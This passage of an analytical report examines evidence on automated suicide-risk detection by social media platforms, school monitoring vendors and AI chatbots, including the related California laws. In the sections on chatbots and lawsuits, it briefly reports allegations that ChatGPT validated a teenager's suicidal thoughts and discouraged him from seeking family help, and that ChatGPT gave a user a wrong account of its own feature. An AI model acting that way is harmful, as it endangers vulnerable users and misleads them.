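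| 2019, in press reports | About 3,500 by fall 2018 | Cases in which the system helped send responders |
| July 2026 | Over 19,000 in 2025 | Referrals to emergency services worldwide |

The counts probably do not measure the same thing. Card's figure of 1,000 dates from September 2018, and the total could hardly have more than tripled by the end of that fall. The 3,500 may include posts that users reported and the software only prioritized for review. The newest figure, from Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), covers any post on Facebook or Instagram that the company considered a credible risk, however it learned of the post. By our calculation, daily referrals rose from about 10 to about 52 between the last two counts, but the increase could reflect more detection, more users, a lower threshold or a broader definition.

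The four counts don't include how many visits were false alarms, what condition the person was in when responders arrived, whether they received care afterward or whether they later died by suicide. Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety, said that privacy rules prevent responders from telling the company what they found, according to a Business Insider article excerpted in Slashdot's *Is Facebook's Suicide-Prevention Tool Doing Any Good?* (2019). A commenter there pointed out that Facebook can still see whether the person posts again and what friends and family write in the following weeks. This measure would be crude, since people also leave a platform after an unwelcome police visit, but the company could have collected it from the start.

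*Facebook's suicide prevention algorithm raises ethical concerns* (New Atlas, 2019) summarizes four police reports that The New York Times obtained on cases Facebook had referred. In one, police found a person who was broadcasting a suicide attempt and intervened in time. In two, they arrived too late. In the fourth, a woman said she had no suicidal intent, but the police did not believe her and made her go to a hospital for an evaluation. Four cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and reporters may not have chosen them at random, but they show that a count of referrals can include rescues, deaths and mistakes.

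Meta's page describes wellness checks as "actions which have saved lives." This is probably true, because responders have reached at least one person during an attempt, but we cannot tell from the counts how many lives the checks have saved.

The referrals are also too few to prevent more than a small share of suicide deaths worldwide. The same page puts those deaths at one every 40 seconds, or about 790,000 a year by our calculation. If each of the 19,000 referrals in 2025 had saved a different person who would otherwise have died, the lives saved would equal about 2.4% of those deaths. The support prompts could have a larger effect because they don't require an emergency and probably reach many more people, but Meta gives no figures for them.

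### The ethics dispute

Ian Barnett of the University of Pennsylvania and John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, argued in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2019 that Facebook's system amounts to medical research. They wanted Facebook to meet the same ethical requirements as researchers and to disclose how the system works and performs. Users had not given informed consent to real-world interventions, and nobody outside the company could tell whether the system was helping. Barnett and Torous thought public health departments were better suited to this work than a company with a duty to its shareholders.

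Marks agrees that the benefits are unknown but draws a different conclusion. He says Barnett and Torous also proposed a tool to track each user's risk over time, which would require a lasting mental health profile of every user. At the time, Facebook said it scored only pieces of content and deleted low scores within 30 days. Marks expects more tracking to improve accuracy only slightly while the company lacks data on who attempts suicide.

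He worries more about what can follow a false alarm. Police may search a person's home without a warrant or detain them, and a hospital may treat them against their will. Their data could leak or be sold. In Singapore, where Facebook had its Asia-Pacific headquarters, attempted suicide was a crime when he wrote, so a referral could have led to prosecution. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* cites the ethicists Joshua Skorburg and Phoebe Friesen, who write that US police killed 1,362 people with mental health problems between 2015 and August 2020. That total covers every kind of police encounter, so it does not measure the danger of wellness checks.

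Facebook defends its system mainly on the grounds of speed, since a friend may not see a post for hours. Meta says on its page that speed is "critical" when someone may be in danger. The company also says that a trained person reviews each case before anyone calls the authorities. Dan Muriello, an engineer on the project, said that the team was not diagnosing anyone, only "trying to get information to the right people quickly." Davis argued that publishing too much about the algorithm would let people "play games with the system."

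Davis's argument is a reason to keep the signals and thresholds secret, but not the results. Knowing what share of wellness checks found a person in danger would not help anyone evade detection. Human review is a safeguard against jokes and misread phrases, but neither the reviewers nor the software receives information about what responders found, so reviewers cannot learn which of their judgments were right.

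Speed is a much stronger argument for monitoring when someone is attempting suicide on a live broadcast, where minutes matter and the danger is visible, than when a person writes that they have felt hopeless for months. Marks accepts monitoring in the first case. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how many of the 19,000 referrals involved visible danger. Meta could work out that number from its reviewers' records and publish it without naming anyone. Marks has also recommended that independent committees monitor such programs for safety and efficacy, much as a safety board did in the outreach trial.

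### Meta's alerts to parents

Instagram now notifies a parent when a teenager tries several searches for terms linked to suicide or self-harm within a short time, a change Meta announced in February 2026 in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support*. The alert comes by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app, with advice on how to talk to the teenager. Instagram was already blocking these searches and showing helplines instead.

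| 2026 | Extension of the alerts |
|---|---|
| Early March | Instagram searches in the US, UK, Australia and Canada |
| May | The European Union, Brazil and India |
| July | Conversations with Meta's chatbot, in the first four countries |
| August 13 | Instagram searches worldwide |
| October | Facebook searches, as reported by Broderick (2026), in *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens' suicide, self-harm searches* |

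Instagram's alerts go only to parents enrolled in its supervision program. Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Meta launched them during two trials over whether its products harm children.

Meta says it chose the threshold by analyzing search behavior and consulting its suicide and self-harm advisers. It accepts that some parents will get an alert without real cause, and warns that too many of these would make all alerts less useful. It has not published the exact threshold, the number of alerts, the share that were false alarms, or what happened to the teenagers.

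An alert could help a parent who didn't know anything was wrong, but it could also make things worse for a teenager whose distress comes from conflict at home. Meta tells teenagers as well as parents about the alerts, so some teenagers may search elsewhere. The staggered launch lets researchers compare countries, but the effect on national figures would probably be too small to detect. Suppose that 10% of teenagers have a supervising parent, the alerts identify half of the teenagers in that group who will attempt suicide, and a parent's response halves their risk. With these invented figures, the national number of attempts would fall by only 2.5%.

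### Software that scans students' accounts

US schools have bought similar detection software on a large scale. Gaggle, one of the main vendors, monitors about six million students in roughly 1,500 districts, according to *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), a Seattle Times and Associated Press investigation. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell such services. Twelve monitor students around the clock and 10 use AI, but only six have people review what the software flags.

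Gaggle's software scans what students write or search for on school devices and accounts. It looks for signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying and violence, and sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers. The reviewers alert the school if they think the problem may be serious, and phone school officials if the danger seems imminent. If nobody answers, the company may ask the police for a wellness check.

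#### Alerts and their consequences

In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle's monitoring software issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in one year, about 10% of those enrolled. Bryan and Lurye report that it flagged over 1,000 documents for suicide and almost 800 for violent threats. Many alerts were serious, but others came from essays or friends joking with each other.

Vendors do not publish their false alarm rates, but the Associated Press calculated one for Lawrence, Kansas, from public records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in 10 months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 set off by homework. The remaining third is the share of alerts, on all subjects, that staff thought worth attention. It is not a PPV as defined here, because it does not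 measure how many students would have attempted suicide.

Officials in Polk County, Florida, reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations under a state law, or about one for every seven alerts by our calculation. In Allegheny County, involuntary hospitalization raised the risk of death among judgment-call cases, though that finding may not apply to children. A district that counts these hospitalizations as successes is assuming that they reduced the students' risk.

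Students also lose privacy. Vancouver accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. These showed that monitoring may have revealed the sexuality or gender identity of at least six students to school officials. The school board in Durham, North Carolina, dropped Gaggle in 2023 after a self-harm alert reportedly outed a student to an unsupportive family. A student in Oklahoma stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her health. If students in distress do the same, the software will miss them. A Vancouver counselor said that Gaggle is good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students find a way around it once they know it is flagging them.

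The counselor also said that families often do not know their child is struggling, and that alerts create an opportunity to help. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In a district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking deliberately used the monitored account to ask staff for help. These cases give good reason to think that monitoring sometimes reaches students whom adults would otherwise have missed. Research is needed to establish how often this happens and what the drawbacks are.

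Independent reviewers have repeatedly found too little evidence to show that school monitoring tools work. *Social Media Surveillance in Schools* (Burke and Bloss, 2020) found no evidence for the companies' claims. *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk* (Herold, 2021) reported that the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, had concluded that no independent research showed the tools could accurately identify students at risk. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024, first published in 2023), from the research organization RAND, found "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. RAND researchers added in TIME that nobody had documented how many at-risk students the software missed, or whether flagged students received care. In January 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics still considered the data insufficient.

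Staffing may matter more than detection. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND report, said that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in schools with too few counselors. Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three school years, about as much as one additional counselor.

#### Studies that measured attempts or deaths

Vendors also publish counts of lives saved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticizes Gaggle for claiming, by its own measure, to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. That claim is very hard to believe. We calculate roughly that if six million students died by suicide at 15.3 per 100,000 a year, the adult rate in the simulation by Ross and colleagues, about 5,500 would die in six years. That is fewer than Gaggle claims to have saved, even though teenagers die by suicide less often than adults.

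The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that the Neosho school district had about two student suicides a year before it adopted monitoring software, and then none. If the average had stayed at two a year, we calculate a 14% chance of a year with none and a 2% chance of two such years in a row. But districts are likely to buy the software after unusually bad years, so we would expect some improvement without it. Many other districts have used such software, and the press is more likely to hear about one where suicides stopped.

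*Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021), by a team from the CDC and the monitoring company Bark, compared 227 students who had a severe suicide or self-harm alert with 1,135 similar students who did not. Students with five or more types of earlier warning sign, such as messages about bullying or depression, had about 79 times the odds of a severe alert (95% confidence interval 34 to 180). The "suicide-related behaviors" in the title were the severe alerts themselves, which were student statements that Bark's software had flagged and its reviewers had confirmed. The study shows that some alerts predict others, but it did not check hospital or death records.

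One study, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, measured deaths. It used difference-in-differences to compare youth suicide rates from 2018 to 2022 in 65 US counties with sustained use of Beacon, a GoGuardian monitoring tool, and 1,236 other counties. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

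An effect this large would require nearly everything to go right. If the tool flagged half of the young people who would otherwise have died, and all of them received care that cut their risk by 53%, the figure Ross and colleagues used for CBT, deaths would fall by about 26.5%. In practice, the tool would miss students who write on their own phones, and some flagged students would get no treatment. A county's rate also includes young people outside the participating schools.

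Other differences between the counties are a more likely explanation for much of the gap. Districts that buy and keep monitoring software may also have more money or counselors. The pandemic affected counties differently, so those with similar rates beforehand may have diverged even without the software. Choosing counties with sustained use also leaves out places that dropped the software, perhaps because it was not working.

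According to its summary, the study supports only limited causal conclusions. GoGuardian (2025) also notes this limit in its marketing, but says the findings "strongly suggest" that such tools may play a meaningful role in prevention. A footnote in the marketing material begins "We analyzed," so the company may have taken part in the research. An independent team could repeat the analysis if GoGuardian released the list of counties and the dates schools started using its tool.

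### A trial that a platform could run

Social media companies reach many more people than health systems do, and a trial could use that reach without withholding help from anyone. Reviewers would first identify everyone who seemed to be in immediate danger, and Meta would refer them to emergency services as it does now. Software would randomly assign the rest to different versions of the support prompt. One group would see the current list of helplines and suggestions. Another would see the same list plus an addition such as a button that opens a chat with a crisis counselor or a short form for writing a safety plan.

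A few weeks later, the platform would invite people in both groups to answer questions from a university team about suicide attempts and care, and only those who consented would take part. The study would need about 8,300 respondents per group to detect a 25% reduction in attempts, by the formula used earlier, if 3% of the comparison group attempt suicide. If one person in 10 answered, the platform would have to show each version to about 83,000 people. The answers would omit anyone who had died, and people who disliked the prompt might be less likely to reply.

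Death records would cover people who did not answer. The steps could work as follows:

1. The platform gives each person a random study number.
2. It sends names, dates of birth and study numbers to a trusted third party, such as a government statistics agency, without any posts or risk scores.
3. It sends the third party a separate file showing which version of the prompt each study number received.
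4. The third party searches the National Death Index and reports only the number of suicides in each group.

The company would not learn who had died, and the researchers would not see what anyone had written. If 0.1% of the comparison group died by suicide within a year, a rate we chose for illustration, the trial would need about 256,000 people per group to detect a 25% reduction in deaths. A clinic could not enroll that many people, but a platform with billions of users might be able to.

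Many users give a false name or birthday, so searches of death records would miss some deaths, and the National Death Index covers only the United States. Searching the records of people who never agreed to it would need approval from an ethics board, and asking for consent when someone sees a crisis prompt could discourage them from using the help it offers. The platform would also have to keep a list of people it had flagged as suicidal for a year or more, which is the kind of record Marks fears. Strict limits on access and a fixed deletion date would reduce this risk but not remove it.

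Meta's incentives may be the largest obstacle to a trial. The company can already say that its actions have saved lives, and a trial might find that a prompt does nothing or does harm, as the online skills training seemed to. Lawyers could use such a finding against Meta in court. Marks points out that suicide prediction on social media falls outside the rules that govern medical research, so a company that prefers not to know whether its prompts work can avoid testing them.

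Schools could run a simpler test in which districts that plan to buy monitoring software start using it in random order, and researchers compare hospital visits for self-harm in state records. In the national survey of high school students, 2% reported an attempt in the past year that needed treatment. At that rate, detecting a 25% reduction would take about 12,500 students per group, and more to account for differences between schools. Gaggle alone monitors hundreds of times that many students.

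## Chatbots that detect a crisis

A chatbot company can read a conversation about suicide as it happens and, unlike a health system or a school, answer within seconds. Companies have published estimates of how many users bring up suicide and how well their chatbots reply. These estimates do not cover what happens after the reply, so they do not show whether a helpline number or a message to a friend prevented an attempt.

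### From a message to a response

Companies usually run separate software that looks for signs of suicide risk in chatbot conversations. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a small AI model that scans active conversations. If the model detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner points the user to a helpline or a trained professional. The model also flags fictional scenarios about suicide, so some people who see the banner are writing stories. According to an Anthropic help page, the banner can also offer a digital safety plan the user can fill in. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) describes a similar referral for its chatbot, Pi. Both companies get their crisis listings from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of helplines.

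OpenAI's ChatGPT has the widest range of responses. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which OpenAI said follow safety guidelines more consistently.

| Response | Example | Who has to act next |
|---|---|---|
| Changed reply | ChatGPT refuses to give harmful instructions and suggests getting help | The user |
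| Helpline message | Claude shows a banner with crisis lines | The user |
| Safety plan | Claude's banner offers a short form | The user |
| Human review | OpenAI's reviewers assess a flagged conversation | The company |
| Notice to someone close | ChatGPT alerts a parent or chosen contact | The parent or contact |
| Emergency services | ChatGPT may encourage the user to contact them | The user |

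In four of the six rows, nothing more happens unless the person in crisis does something. A banner provides no follow-up, whereas a VA clinician who gets no answer can call again.

### Telling a parent or a friend

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT, which can alert a parent when a teenager's linked account shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) extended the idea to adults in May 2026. The feature works only for people who have set it up:

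1. The user names one adult in the settings, and that person must accept an invitation within a week.
2. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
3. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
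4. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short email, text message or app notification.

In the notification, OpenAI tells the contact only that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks them to check in, and links to advice on how to do so. The notification includes no part of the conversation, which protects the user's privacy but leaves the contact to judge how urgent the situation is. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect what the person is experiencing. The hour is a target, and the announcement does not give actual response times.

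The feature is optional, so enrollment limits how many attempts it can prevent. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of the users who will attempt suicide have a contact, OpenAI recognizes the danger in 60% of those cases, 80% of the contacts then get in touch in time, and this halves the risk. The feature would prevent 1.2% of attempts, or 12% if 50% of those users had a contact.

OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact but gave no numbers. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature does not yet work in voice conversations. OpenAI said that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to a user who types about suicidal thoughts. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention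 at Johns Hopkins, said it would be ideal to offer it to everyone before an emergency.

### How many users mention suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Based on about 800 million weekly users, The Decoder calculated that the first figure amounts to 1.2 million people a week.

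The weekly figure cannot be compared directly with surveys that ask about the past year. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people wrote such messages every week and, by our calculation, 7.8% if different people wrote them each week.

The estimate also depends on software that makes mistakes, and even a low error rate can distort it when few users write such messages. Suppose that 1.2 million users actually write them, and that the software detects 80% of those users but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 960,000 people correctly and 800,000 wrongly, and the company would estimate that 0.22% of users write such messages instead of 0.15%. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of these conversations.

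A flag is correct here if the conversation fits OpenAI's definition, whether or not the person goes on to attempt suicide. ChatGPT's users make up about a tenth of the world's population. If they also accounted for a tenth of the roughly 790,000 suicides worldwide each year, about 1,500 of them would die by suicide each week. Even if all 1,500 were among the 1.2 million people identified, we calculate that about one in 800 of those identified would die that week.

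### How OpenAI scores the replies

OpenAI reports that an updated version of GPT-5, released in October 2025, met its standard in 91% of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the version released that August. To calculate such a score, a company takes these steps:

1. It writes a guide to desired and undesired replies. OpenAI had help from mental health experts.
2. It assembles test conversations. OpenAI used more than 1,000, chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies.
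3. The chatbot answers each one.
4. A grader compares each answer with the guide. For this score, the grader was automated.
5. The company divides the number of acceptable answers by the total.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives two more scores for the same update. They measure only whether a reply avoided content that OpenAI's policies prohibit, and language models graded the replies.

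| Test | August version | October version | Fall in failures (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply meets OpenAI's standard on self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| No prohibited content, self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| No prohibited content, requests for self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |

OpenAI also estimated that inadequate replies on these subjects had fallen by 65% in real use. The improvement appears in every test, so it is probably real, but its size depends on the test. The scores do not measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the test cases for their difficulty.

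Psychiatrists and psychologists graded a smaller set of 630 responses about self-harm and suicide, and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older one. Across all the mental health subjects they reviewed, clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of judgments, so a given clinician might not approve of the same 91% of replies that the automated grader found consistent with OpenAI's guide.

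Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and other groups, says the industry has not agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts or on what an appropriate reply is. Two companies could therefore both report a 95% success rate for chatbots that behave quite differently.

The share of acceptable replies measures what the chatbot did, and accuracy measures how well the software detects risk. A chatbot could score 100% on both even if every user ignored its advice.

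### Tests by outside researchers

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared general-purpose chatbots with companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, and the general-purpose chatbots did much better. When a simulated user expressed suicidal thoughts, general-purpose chatbots gave a crisis referral in 82.9% of tests, compared with 5.4% for companion apps. The rate for general-purpose chatbots rose to 96.7% once the user was planning an attempt. Companion apps averaged 6.83 instances of nonjudgmental listening per test, about 60% as many as the general-purpose chatbots, but rarely directed the user to anyone else. A test counted as a failure if the chatbot gave harmful information even once, however kind its other replies were.

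Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media for families, found that Claude showed crisis resources when testers signaled a crisis, and kept doing so when they pushed back or changed the subject.

A chatbot that refers a user to help may also stop inviting them to talk. Judd and Vaz (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that the model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as the user gave more signs of risk, which is contrary to good clinical practice. They warn that users might feel dismissed and less willing to seek help. A chatbot that gave a hotline number and ended the conversation could have this effect and still do well on a referral test.

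These studies test chatbots on invented or staged conversations, which is safer than testing them on people in crisis. *Please Reach Out* (2026) measures how well chatbots refer users to human support, using disclosures that the researchers wrote and labeled themselves. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines conversations in which users turn the referral down, but it still studies only the chatbot's next reply.

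### What users do after a referral

The best figures on this step come from a study by Glasner and colleagues of a chatbot backed by clinicians. Only about one in 11 participants who set off an alert completed a safety plan. A chatbot that only shows a phone number would probably do worse.

Helpline data cannot yet show what effect chatbot referrals have. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026) reports that contacts with 988, the US crisis line, rose 11.5% from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. Chatbot referrals may have contributed, but so may publicity and greater need. According to GAO, SAMHSA measures the line's capacity mainly by the number of contacts, the share answered and the time to answer, none of which shows who was referred by a chatbot. Companies could count how many users tap the helpline link, and crisis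 counselors could ask people how they found the number, but neither measure would show whether suicide attempts or deaths fell.

### Does the evidence on social connection transfer?

OpenAI justifies Trusted Contact with expert guidance that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide. Arthur Evans, head of the American Psychological Association, says in the announcement that naming someone in advance can make it easier to reach out.

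The argument is plausible, but a protective factor is a characteristic of people who are less likely to die by suicide, and a program that adds a little of it may not lower risk by the same amount. People who can name a trusted adult already have some protective connection, and people with nobody to name cannot use the feature. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. She doubted that a chatbot could help them get past that belief or replace a trained clinician in helping them choose a contact.

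The closest tested program to Trusted Contact is the safety plan. Ruth's plan listed her sister, and Ruth called her herself. With Trusted Contact, ChatGPT also encourages the user to contact her, but it may message the sister too, and her only preparation is the invitation and a link. In the jail trial, safety plans with follow-up calls from clinicians reduced suicide attempts but did not significantly change people's sense of belonging, so the benefit may have little to do with connection. Caring contacts are another possible parallel, but a care team sends them, and they go to the patient.

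An alert could also do harm. A contact might panic and call the police, or a user might stop confiding in the chatbot and tell nobody. The opt-in design and the advance warning reduce these risks, since the user chooses the contact and can remove them at any time.

Ursula Whiteside, who heads the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now, told NPR that focus groups of people who have had suicidal thoughts asked for a similar feature, a contact they could set up while thinking clearly. This is good evidence that some people would use the feature, but not that it prevents attempts.

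OpenAI could test the feature by showing the invitation to a random half of the users who write about suicide. This would not withhold the feature from anyone, because the other half could still find it in the settings. If everyone invited signed up, the 8,300 people per group calculated earlier would be enough to detect a 25% reduction in attempts. If only 10% signed up because of the invitation, the reduction across the whole invited group would be 2.5%, and by the same formula the trial would need about 830,000 people per group. ChatGPT may have that many users who write about suicide, but OpenAI would have as much trouble as a social media company finding out what happened to them.

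### What deaths and lawsuits can show

*AB 1988* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists 11 cases in which a chatbot allegedly urged a user to harm themselves or contributed to them doing so. Ten of the users died by suicide, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. ChatGPT allegedly validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking help from his family.

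Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote, whether it displayed a helpline and whether anyone at the company intervened. In another case on the list, a 26-year-old man told ChatGPT about his preparations, and nobody alerted the authorities. This evidence is enough to justify fixing a product, and a company does not need a trial to decide that its chatbot should never encourage suicide.

The logs do not show whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. People who are already suicidal are more likely to discuss suicide with one, and case reports have no comparison group. At the average suicide rate, thousands of ChatGPT users would die by suicide each month even if the product had no effect on anyone. The small number of known cases does not show that the harm is rare, because many families never see the conversations. Lawsuits also leave out the people a chatbot helped. The family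 of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III settled with Character.AI in January 2026, but the settlement does not establish what caused his death.

To estimate how crisis detection by chatbots affects suicide deaths, researchers would need the chat records of users who died by suicide and of similar users who did not. Only the companies that run the chatbots hold enough of these records.

### What the law requires companies to report

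California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and to publish details of their protocols for doing so. Anthropic has published such a protocol for Claude. From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referral notifications they issued, along with their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The report may include nothing else, so it cannot include data on helpline use, suicide attempts or deaths.

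A company can refer fewer users than another and still report more referral notifications. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 users who express suicidal thoughts. The first refers 9,000 of them once each and reports 9,000 notifications. The second refers only 3,000, but notifies each of them four times and reports 12,000.

A legislative analysis, California Legislature's *SB 243*, describes an earlier draft of the law that required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject first. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also described an earlier draft, with regular independent audits. The final law requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but not to report the results.

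It is also unclear which chatbots the reports will cover. Eichen and Leong (2026) expect in *Adam's Law* that the state's definition of a companion chatbot will include some general-purpose ones. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are lobbying states for wording that would exempt some of their key products.

#### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, named after Adam Raine, in September 2026, with OpenAI's support. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from July 2027 an operator that decides a child is in credible and imminent danger must either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that companies will have to alert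 parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law lets them provide the crisis line instead.

An operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must notify a parent, if it has not already done so, and keep the records for at least three years. This could help investigators in individual cases, but the law does not require operators to look for such cases or count them. Independent auditors will check whether larger companies follow their own safety policies and describe how the companies tested them. The first audits of existing chatbots are due by January 2029.

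#### A proposal to pause the conversation

A third California bill, *AB 1988* (GovBuddy, 2026), would have required more detailed reports. A chatbot would warn a user after the first credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others. After a second within 72 hours, it would stop replying until a person had reviewed the conversation. Operators would report every detection, the length of every pause and what they did next. The bill passed the Assembly, but a Senate committee canceled its final hearing in June at the bill author's request.

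Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, which sponsored the bill, argued that chatbots are not equipped to care for people in crisis. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, replied that fixed rules could stop companies from adapting to new evidence. The International Association for Suicide Prevention says in *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* that chatbots may widen access to support but raise questions of safety and accountability. It has a taskforce preparing guidance.

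The bill's supporters expect a pause to help a user in crisis, while Judd and Vaz worry that the user will feel abandoned when the chatbot withdraws. The bill's findings cite crisis counseling research in which pauses made distress less intense, but a counselor stays with the person during a pause. A trial could compare suicide attempts among users whose chatbot pauses with attempts among users whose chatbot continues the conversation and keeps offering human help. The bill's reports would have covered what companies detected and did, but not whether users went on to attempt suicide.
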